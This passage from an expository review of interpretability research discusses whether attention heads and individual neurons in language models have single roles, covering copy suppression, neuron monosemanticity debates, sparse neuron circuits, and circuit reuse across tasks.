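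The head responds to different features in each setting, so it is hard to tell whether it has one job or many. Luger and colleagues found that the "correct answer" feature is almost at right angles to other features that mark relevant content in the residual stream, but the head's weights map them close together. When they repeated the analysis for the year-linking behavior of the line-width head, only other features about years came close. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they aren't fully convinced, because they had examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to check against every passage.

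The fourth head, in a middle layer, seems to attend to the odd one out. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

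The weights help explain this. A head compares a query vector from the attending position with a key vector from each earlier position, and attends more to positions where the two match. For this head, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was nearly unrelated to the keys of foreign cities, at 0.01. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a positive similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relationship.

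But the 98% comes from sentences written to test this one pattern, so it doesn't measure how much of the head's activity the pattern explains. The results on real text were unclear. Some of the passages had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned only places from one region.

In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. So the head was responding to information stored at the word "a", which a list of the words it attends to would not have revealed. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only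 part of what the head does with places.

### Heads with several jobs

Many attention heads have several jobs, as the line-width head does. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a dictionary of features on the outputs of each attention layer, found the ten features most closely tied to each head, and judged whether those features were related. The ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

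That estimate depends on what a person recognizes as related. The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 uses different features for quizzes and dialogues, so this method might count it as having many jobs. Kissane and colleagues did check one head without the dictionary. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the indirect-object circuit, appeared to copy digits (as in a series of captions numbered "2/8" and "5/8") and to complete web addresses. They wrote test texts for both behaviors, and on each, ablating 10.2 did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer.

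*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head in Pythia-1.4B known for continuing sequences, such as predicting "Tuesday" from "Monday". In 128 random passages, the researchers looked for tokens that the model predicted less well without the head's direct effect. Besides continuing sequences, the head helped complete acronyms, copied earlier tokens, and favored items from later in a sequence, such as "third" after "first". Continuing sequences accounted for 38% of the head's benefit, and another 29% of the benefit fell outside all four categories.

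The number of jobs a head appears to do also depends on how finely a researcher divides them. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B as the model processed passages from four novels. He sorted each head's attention into twelve operations according to which token it landed on, such as the previous token, a token 17 to 64 places back, or an earlier occurrence of the current word. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. For the median head, the main operation accounted for only 23% of the attention counted. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure, although their attention was the same. The categories are also mostly based on distance, so a head that always attended to the subject of a sentence would be spread across several of them while doing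 one job.

### One job shared by several heads

Luger and colleagues distinguish a head that has several jobs from a job that several heads share. In neurons, the two usually occur together. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it has two jobs, later components can separate them only by using the activity of other neurons. A head can write in many directions, so later components can separate its jobs using that head's output alone. The line-width head might do all three of its jobs on its own.

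The second possibility is that a group of heads performs a computation that can be understood only by studying the heads together. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model. Researchers have produced forms of it in small networks built for the purpose, but it isn't clear that heads in real models work the same way. Even the heads that jointly determine where Claude Haiku 3.5 breaks a line aren't an example, because each can be understood on its own.

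Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a partial example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces that could extend across all the heads in a layer. In one layer, a single pair of pieces appeared to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing one piece of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any of the other pieces that shape the queries made no noticeable difference.

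Several heads share one mechanism for attending to recent tokens. This behavior is easy to see in a single head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it isn't the hidden kind that Luger and colleagues are looking for. The heads may also divide part of the work, since Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that different heads read different information from the tokens they attend to.

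### One rule for the negative name mover

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the best example of a head with one main role on ordinary text. In the indirect-object task, it lowers the logit of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues explained this as one case of a general rule they called copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the token's logit, which helps the model predict "war". In the Mary-and-John sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head lowers the logit of "Mary".

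They tested the rule on OpenWebText, a reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head helped most, and 80% of the sample fit the rule. They also used the head's weights to check both of its halves. For about 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. For about 96%, a prediction of a token matched that token more closely than any other.

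To measure how much of the head's effect the rule explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowered that token's own logit. They then calculated

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule only}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

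where $D$ is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. If keeping only the rule changed the predictions as much as mean-ablating the head's direct effect, the score would be 0. If it changed nothing, the score would be 1. The result was 76.9%.

The result depends on how the experiment is scored. The rule accounts for 82% of the head's average effect on prediction error, but only 45% when increases and decreases in error can't cancel out. More seriously, when McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to other late heads, many scored above 50%, although none scored as high as head 10.7. So part of the 76.9% seems to come from what the procedure leaves intact in any head.

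A stricter version computed the head's attention using only the predictions of tokens already in the text. It recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after the researchers allowed for related words and fitted an adjustment for each token. They concluded that the head has other important functions, and they can't say exactly when it suppresses a token or by how much. Still, the rule is precise enough for them to calculate how much of the effect it doesn't account for, which Luger and colleagues can't yet do for the answer-selection head.

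The rule describes the head's typical behavior, but the role that training selected it for remains uncertain. GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident in its predictions, and removing the head's direct effect makes it underconfident. McDougall and colleagues report the effect in this direction, though it seems backward for a head that lowers predictions. Such heads may form to restrain confident guesses, or to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds some evidence from training. In models of three sizes, it identifies the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in sentences like the indirect-object ones and traces it back through training. Suppression developed later than copying, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

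### Which heads depend on context

Another way to study ordinary text is to ask how predictable a head is, without first guessing its job. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, did this for every head in GPT-2 small. They measured $W_{st}$, the average attention that a head gives from a token of type $s$ (say, "said") to a token of type $t$ (say, "he") when both are present. For a particular text $X$ in which each type appears once, they predicted

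$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}$$

Suppose a head attending from "said" gives on average 0.3 of its attention to "he" and 0.1 to "the". If those were the only tokens available, the method would predict attention shares of 0.75 and 0.25. It combines these shares with the average information the head copies from each type of token. The prediction does not depend on word order.

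Adler and colleagues then ranked the heads by how far their actual output, averaged for each type of token, departed from the prediction. All three name movers and several induction heads were among the top twenty:

| Head | Known role | Rank among 144 heads | Attention to the induction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Induction | 9 | 0.93 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 11 | 0.45 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 12 | 0.44 |
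| 10.6 | Backup name mover | 13 | 0.28 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 15 | 0.92 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 18 | 0.35 |

The last column comes from a standard test in which the model reads a sequence of random tokens twice. The column gives the average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy. Most random tokens aren't names, so "name mover" is too narrow a description of what head 9.9 can do. But the test doesn't show how the head typically behaves, because ordinary text rarely looks like a repeated random sequence.

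Duplicate-token heads were near the bottom of the ranking, since attention to copies of the same token is easy to predict from token types. Several previous-token heads were also near the bottom. Predictions for these heads are poor in any one text because they don't account for word order and so can't identify the previous token. But the errors cancel over many texts, because the average attention reflects how often each type of token comes before each other type. A head with a low rank can therefore still depend on context in individual texts.

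Adler and colleagues suggest that the ranking reflects a division of labor. Some heads apply the same simple rule everywhere and store information, such as which token came before. Later heads retrieve that information when it is relevant. This would explain why induction heads rank high and the previous-token heads that supply their information rank low.

A high rank still doesn't show what a head does. Five of the top seven heads carry information about position in the text. The researchers couldn't confidently describe what head 6.2, which ranks fourth, is doing. For head 9.8, which ranks eighth, they decoded the eight largest departures from the prediction, and each indicated the document's topic.

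### Unused information and rare inputs

A head can attend strongly to a token while contributing almost nothing. Its attention shares must add up to 1, so it has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to copy. In Oskin's census, about 60% of all attention went to "sinks", mostly uninformative tokens such as the marker at the start of the text. The percentages for the twelve operations exclude this attention. Even when a head copies something informative, later components may not use it. Kissane et al. and McDougall et al. tested this by ablation. In the four Claude case studies, the researchers changed the input text but didn't remove the heads, so their results describe the heads' typical behavior, not how much they contribute.

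Broad samples also contain few rare inputs, and a list of a head's strongest examples may contain none. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples for the answer-selection head wouldn't have learned that it answers multiple-choice questions. Researchers knew it did because they had already studied that task, and they found the head's more general behavior only when they looked at other text.

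## Whether single neurons have one main job

Many researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis and turned to learned features, though a neuron ought to be easier to describe than an attention head because it always writes along the same fixed vector. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in a program run by Anthropic argued that neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed, and critics replied within weeks.

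### The older case against neurons

The best-known counterexample was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations.

Neurons scored poorly when researchers rated them in bulk. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that Anthropic researchers graded the neurons of a one-layer language model in 2023 on a rubric with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

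Even a neuron that seemed to have one clear job could mislead a researcher who looked at only one dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, that seemed to encode one simple concept on one dataset and a different concept on another. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, gives the average as 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, where a neuron with one stable job would have only one. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and BERT represented the datasets differently enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart.

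Superposition was the usual explanation for polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, since researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons and superposition is one theory of why it occurs. A network with enough neurons for all its features could still have polysemantic neurons, for example if the features lay at right angles to one another but didn't line up with single neurons.

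The older view is still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, says that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, and gives superposition as one reason.

### The estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one job

Cammarata helped make the case for superposition and has since changed his mind. In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he and others at Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had a single main job, often with minor uses close to it, and that about 7% had two related jobs. They couldn't yet explain the other 2–4%.

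A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current models, activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron then adds its fixed vector or the exact opposite of that vector. Describing the two cases separately makes sense, but it also raises the count of single-job cases, because a neuron with one job at each pole enters the estimate as two poles with one job each instead of one neuron with two jobs.

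The estimate comes with a theory of why a neuron's triggers can look unrelated, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. In this theory, a neuron starts to respond during training to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call these triggers an arbitrary mixture.

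Watching a neuron grow this way also gives some evidence about its selected role, though it doesn't show that the response to "diy" was lowering the loss when it appeared.

Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition concerns InceptionV1, the image model in which he and Olah first described it. Their example was a car feature that the network seemed to store across a set of dog neurons and read back later. Cammarata has since found that no neuron in a later layer reads that combination. He blames the incoherence of InceptionV1's late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

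Goodfire also trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining cars with something unrelated. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did combine unrelated features when they were too small to represent each one separately, so superposition is possible. That doesn't establish how much superposition large trained networks contain, and results from one image architecture can't settle the question for language models.

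Earlier results also suggested that architecture matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that replacing the nonlinear function in a language model's MLP layers raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis. The change may also have made other features harder to find. In AlexNet, an older image model, neurons did worse than a simple alternative, principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on these components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons.

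### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how finely a researcher divides jobs, as does the number of jobs an attention head has. Cammarata acknowledges this and lists several factors that change the figure, including how weak an activation the researcher still counts, how deep in the network the neuron is, and whether closely related idioms in two languages are grouped together.

Whether a neuron seems to have one main job depends heavily on whether weak activations are counted. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata argues that weak activations mostly add related things, so they broaden a neuron's job without making it unintelligible. When he looked more closely at smaller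 samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the exact percentage matters little compared with why several things share a neuron.

That is a reasonable reply to someone who objects that steam engines aren't the *Titanic*, but saying that a neuron's jobs are related is different from saying that it has one job. The two claims allow different predictions, and almost any two topics are related in some way. A researcher who learned that a neuron had grown outward from "iy" probably wouldn't have guessed "do it yourself". A label that covers both has the same weakness as Price and Friston's "sensorimotor integration".

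Definitions don't settle whether a neuron has one main job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows a concept to have no natural human description, as long as someone who has identified it can recognize the same information in different contexts. By that standard, an odd-looking collection of inputs that activate a neuron might be a single concept that people have no word for. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) groups a network's inputs into clusters and finds that a substantial fraction of the active neurons specialize in one cluster. It counts such a neuron as monosemantic if its score for activating on that cluster is above one half, though a neuron can pass this cutoff and still activate a good deal on other inputs.

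### The neuron that adds "John"

Some of a neuron's triggers can look unrelated until the researcher checks how the neuron affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which activates on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward predicting "John".

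The neuron has a gate, like most neurons in recent language models. For a residual stream $x$, it computes

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

and adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed vectors. SiLU is a nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. So $g$ controls whether the gate is open, and when it is open, $u$ determines the sign of the activation. In this neuron, the gate opens only when $u \cdot x$ is negative. The neuron therefore always writes $-w$ when it has much effect, and $-w$ favors "John".

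The vectors $g$ and $u$ can pick out many kinds of context, but all of these contexts lead to the same vector, so a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still make one consistent contribution. An automated description of when this neuron activates, written for an earlier project, doesn't mention John. Someone who read only that description, or only the passages, could easily conclude that the neuron was polysemantic.

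Cammarata reports the same mistake with the *Titanic* neuron. An automated tool found "unrelated jobs" for it, but in many of those passages the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the text before the neuron fired.

Describing a neuron by what it writes leaves out when it fires, though. From the description "adds John", a researcher can predict what will happen if the neuron fires. To predict when it will fire, the researcher still needs to know about password crackers, Gospels and whatever other kinds of John the neuron covers. The short description and the list of triggers are both correct, but they cover different halves of the neuron's input-output rule.

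Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This answers a second old objection, that the way a network represents a concept changes from layer to layer.

The 1% is not comparable with Cammarata's 90%. It is a percentage of the occasions on which a neuron writes something, and it reflects only the output, so a neuron with a hundred unrelated triggers and one output would not count as a problem. It also depends on how Shone and Dunlap interpreted vectors, which was with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This method estimates what a direction inside the network represents by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes there would affect later results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits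 Updates*, note that some positions have very noisy values that corrupt the average, and developed an improved version.

A deeper difficulty is that one vector can have several meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model toward one task but, when added together, steered it toward an unrelated one. Both results matter for neurons because a neuron's vector varies in strength from token to token and is always added to those of other neurons. Hewitt optimized his vectors to behave this way, so his results show that such effects are possible, but not that they are typical of neurons. Still, an average reading of the John neuron's vector doesn't guarantee that it has the same effect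 at every strength.

### Facts spread over readable neurons

Even if each neuron has one job, the network may need many of them for a single fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still work out how the model arrived at it, even though the computation was distributed. The result fits Yavuz's finding that more than one group of neurons could often change the same answer.

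In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that a simple behavior may need only a few neurons. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is", and scored the model by the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

To choose neurons, they gave each one an attribution score. The score multiplies how much a neuron's activation differs between the singular and plural sentences by how sensitive the logit difference is to that neuron. If the activation differs by 2 and the logit difference changes by 0.3 for each unit, the score is 0.6. They estimated the sensitivity from a version of the model in which the nonlinear steps stay fixed at their values for the sentence. Then they kept the highest-scoring neurons and mean-ablated the rest in the original model:

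$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{whole}) - m(\text{none})}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit, no neurons or all neurons are left intact. If it is 4 for the whole model, 0 with all neurons ablated and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, which should bring the logit difference close to its value with all neurons ablated.

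About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Reaching those scores with learned features took about as many units. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP block's outputs, which mix its neurons' activations together. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

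A small circuit doesn't show that its members have only one job, since the same 200 neurons could do other things on other text. For that reason, the team's second experiment is more informative about roles. They gave the instruction-tuned version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. For this question, they found 257 neurons with high scores, and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups:

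| Group | Example from the neurons' descriptions | Changing the group changed the model's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | "Capital" in several languages | Yes |
| State | Statehood | No |
| Dallas | Various Texas locations | Yes |
| Texas | — | Yes |
| Say a capital | Descriptions that include "capital" | Yes |
| Say Austin | Words ending in "un" | Yes |

When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state, which is good evidence for the group's contribution. The roles of single neurons are less clear. One neuron in the Dallas group has a description that is mainly about Houston, and a neuron whose place in the circuit is to help say "Austin" has the odd description "words ending in 'un'". The team also chose the 23 by hand and picked a suitable strength for each intervention, so the experiment can't show what fraction of the 257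 neurons have a clear job.

Arora and colleagues tested one neuron in the "say a capital" group on all 50 of their questions, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. The neuron's automatic description is of the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most of the questions, scaling the activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So this neuron makes much the same contribution across many states, though all 50 questions have the same form.

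### Roles sorted by circuit

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence on later components when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The model seems to depend very little on weak activations, and this is the best argument for ignoring them when naming a neuron's job. However, the 2.9% is an average, which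 can stay low even if the model does much worse on a few rare kinds of text.

Next, Tigges and colleagues asked whether a neuron was doing the same thing in the network each time it fired, rather than whether the passages that activated it looked similar to a person. They traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons it affected, then grouped firings with similar connections into clusters they call modes. Two passages can therefore belong to the same mode even if they look unrelated, or to different modes even if they share a word.

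Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For instance, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but say that even these usually have a few modes that their methods can identify.

This gives "one main job" a firmer meaning than a judgment that two topics are related does. It is also closer to Craver's account, in which a part's role includes its place among the other parts. Someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. The "main" job is the one that has most of the effect in the text sampled, so the tornado mode could become the main one if the model processed only weather reports.

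Research agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Given a description, predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict its activation token by token, and use the predictions in place of the real values | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it |
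| Write new text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger firing than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% is weak evidence that the description is precise, because random text is seldom about Colorado and a judge could do well even with a vague description such as "places in the American West". Replacing the neuron's activations with predicted ones is a much harder test, because a vague description would give the wrong activations. But the 73% applies only where the neuron fires strongly, and it is a share of the damage that could be restored, not of all the damage. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of this is restorable, recovering 73% would lower the loss by about 0.058.

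The third test shows that the description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, including in text outside the original sample. It can't show that nothing else does, because a neuron with a second, undiscovered job could pass all three tests if that job was rare in the text the researchers used.

### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons.

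In every dense family they tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
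| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with each of the 286,000 neurons having one job. But they make it harder to get from understanding neurons to understanding what the model is doing on a given token. Arora and colleagues had already found that their more complete circuits contained too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

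The replication also weakens the argument for ignoring weak activations. Goodfire's model needed only 7.8% of the neurons measured, but a dense model needed 21.5%. The dense model therefore relies on many activations that are only moderately strong, and a description fitted to the strongest few percent may not apply to them. The 7.8% figure also depends on which neurons are counted, because Tigges and colleagues left out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking all of them together reduced the share needed to 12%.

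The kind of model may also matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared twelve models and found that neurons inside the experts of mixture-of-experts models were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The difference was larger when the router chose fewer experts. Routing could explain part of this. If an expert receives only certain tokens, its neurons will look selective even if they would respond to many others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

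So Tigges and colleagues may have chosen a favorable kind of model. That objection doesn't apply to Cammarata's 90% figure, which comes from a dense model, and he reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar. But nobody outside Goodfire has yet published a test of that figure. inneratom-ai plans a test in which people or models would label neurons.

### The text behind the labels

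Five years after the BERT study, the choice of text is still a weak point. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that a theory of neurons should be judged by what it predicts in unfamiliar situations, because the unexpected behavior of models is a large part of why people want to understand them. The post asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and lists kinds of text on which it would like to see the methods tried:

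- new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and similar documents that later training has given special weight
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The post reports no experiments, so it gives no reason to think that the labels would fail on any particular item. But the proposal follows directly from the BERT result, in which neurons seemed to change their meaning with the dataset even though their weights stayed the same. A sample of 10 billion tokens is far broader than any of those datasets, and the modes that Tigges and colleagues found include some rare ones. But a job that a neuron performs only on jailbreaks might still hardly appear in the sample.

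Testing a neuron by its output would help here. If the John neuron fired on a string of random words, a list of its usual triggers would be useless, but a researcher could still check whether it was raising the probability of "John". If it was, the label would still be accurate after a change of text that made the old descriptions fail.

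## Whether a role found on one task holds on others

Researchers usually assign a role to a component after studying it on one task. Wang and colleagues named the name mover heads after studying a task in which the model chooses between two people's names. The label would be more useful if it also predicted what those heads do when the model picks a color or continues a list. Observing heads on ordinary text, as in *HeadVis*, can suggest that a role extends beyond the original task, but researchers have to repeat the causal tests under new conditions to confirm it.

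### Reuse on similar tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the indirect-object task with one about colored objects. A prompt for the second task might describe a table holding a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's color. They used path patching to trace the circuits for both tasks in GPT-2 Medium, because GPT-2 small does badly on the colored-objects task.

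Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. Most of the heads that copied the right name also copied the right color, though their order of importance changed.

The other seven heads reflect how the tasks differ. In the name task, three inhibition heads turn the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name, and a negative mover lowers that name's logit. In the color task, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about which object the question concerns and direct the movers toward its color. When the researchers stopped those three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the accuracy of guessing among the three colors. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect.

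The inhibition heads were still active on the color task. Head 12.3 attended to the color words and suppressed both the right color and the wrong ones, so its output didn't help the mover heads select the right one. Replacing the inhibition heads' outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit act as it does with names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%.

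So an inhibition head can follow much the same input-output rule on both tasks but help on one and slightly hurt performance on the other. The repair is better evidence of reuse than the number of shared heads, because the later heads responded to the adjustment as expected from the name circuit.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, chose tasks that were closer together. GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months, scattered through sentences such as a list of people and their birth months. The table shows how much of the logit difference the circuit lost when they removed each head:

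| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 19% | — |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Attention patterns suggested what some of these heads do. In a prompt with the months in order and the numerals shuffled, head 4.4 linked the months to one another but did not link the numerals to one another, while head 1.5 did both. Head 9.1 attended to the latest member of the sequence. The same description of head 4.4 seems to fit all three tasks, but the head matters about twice as much for months.

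Head 0.1 is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues listed it as a duplicate-token head, but continuing a list of months doesn't obviously require finding a duplicate. The prompts do repeat phrases such as "was born in", so the head could be detecting repetition here too. Or the head may do something so basic that it would appear in the circuit for almost any task.

### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

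*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this second possibility by removing one task's circuit and measuring how much performance drops on other tasks. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each and six tasks: two-digit addition, true/false logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about an object's color, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard.

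For each prompt, the researchers ranked all attention heads and MLP blocks by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made this cut on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They zero-ablated each circuit in turn, measured accuracy on every task, and calculated

$$\text{gap}_A = D_A(\text{own circuit}) - \text{average of } D_A(\text{each other task's circuit})$$

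where $D_A$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points. If removing the addition circuit cost 60 points on addition and removing the other five circuits cost 58 on average, the gap would be 2, and the circuit would hardly be specific to addition at all.

They repeated all this with single neurons, and with two ways of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP, which are both versions of the attribution score that Arora and colleagues used. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the original and altered prompts, while RelP holds the nonlinear steps fixed, as Arora and colleagues did.

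| Parts in the circuit | Average gap, EAP-IG | Average gap, RelP | Typical share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 89% (EAP-IG), 78% (RelP) |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 4% (EAP-IG), 5% (RelP) |

When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their task, except on the indirect-object task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, few of the same neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

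Both methods show this contrast, but their circuits often contain different components. Overlap here is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, an EAP-IG circuit and a RelP circuit overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Whether a head belongs to "the addition circuit" can therefore depend more on the method used to estimate effects than on whether the task is addition.

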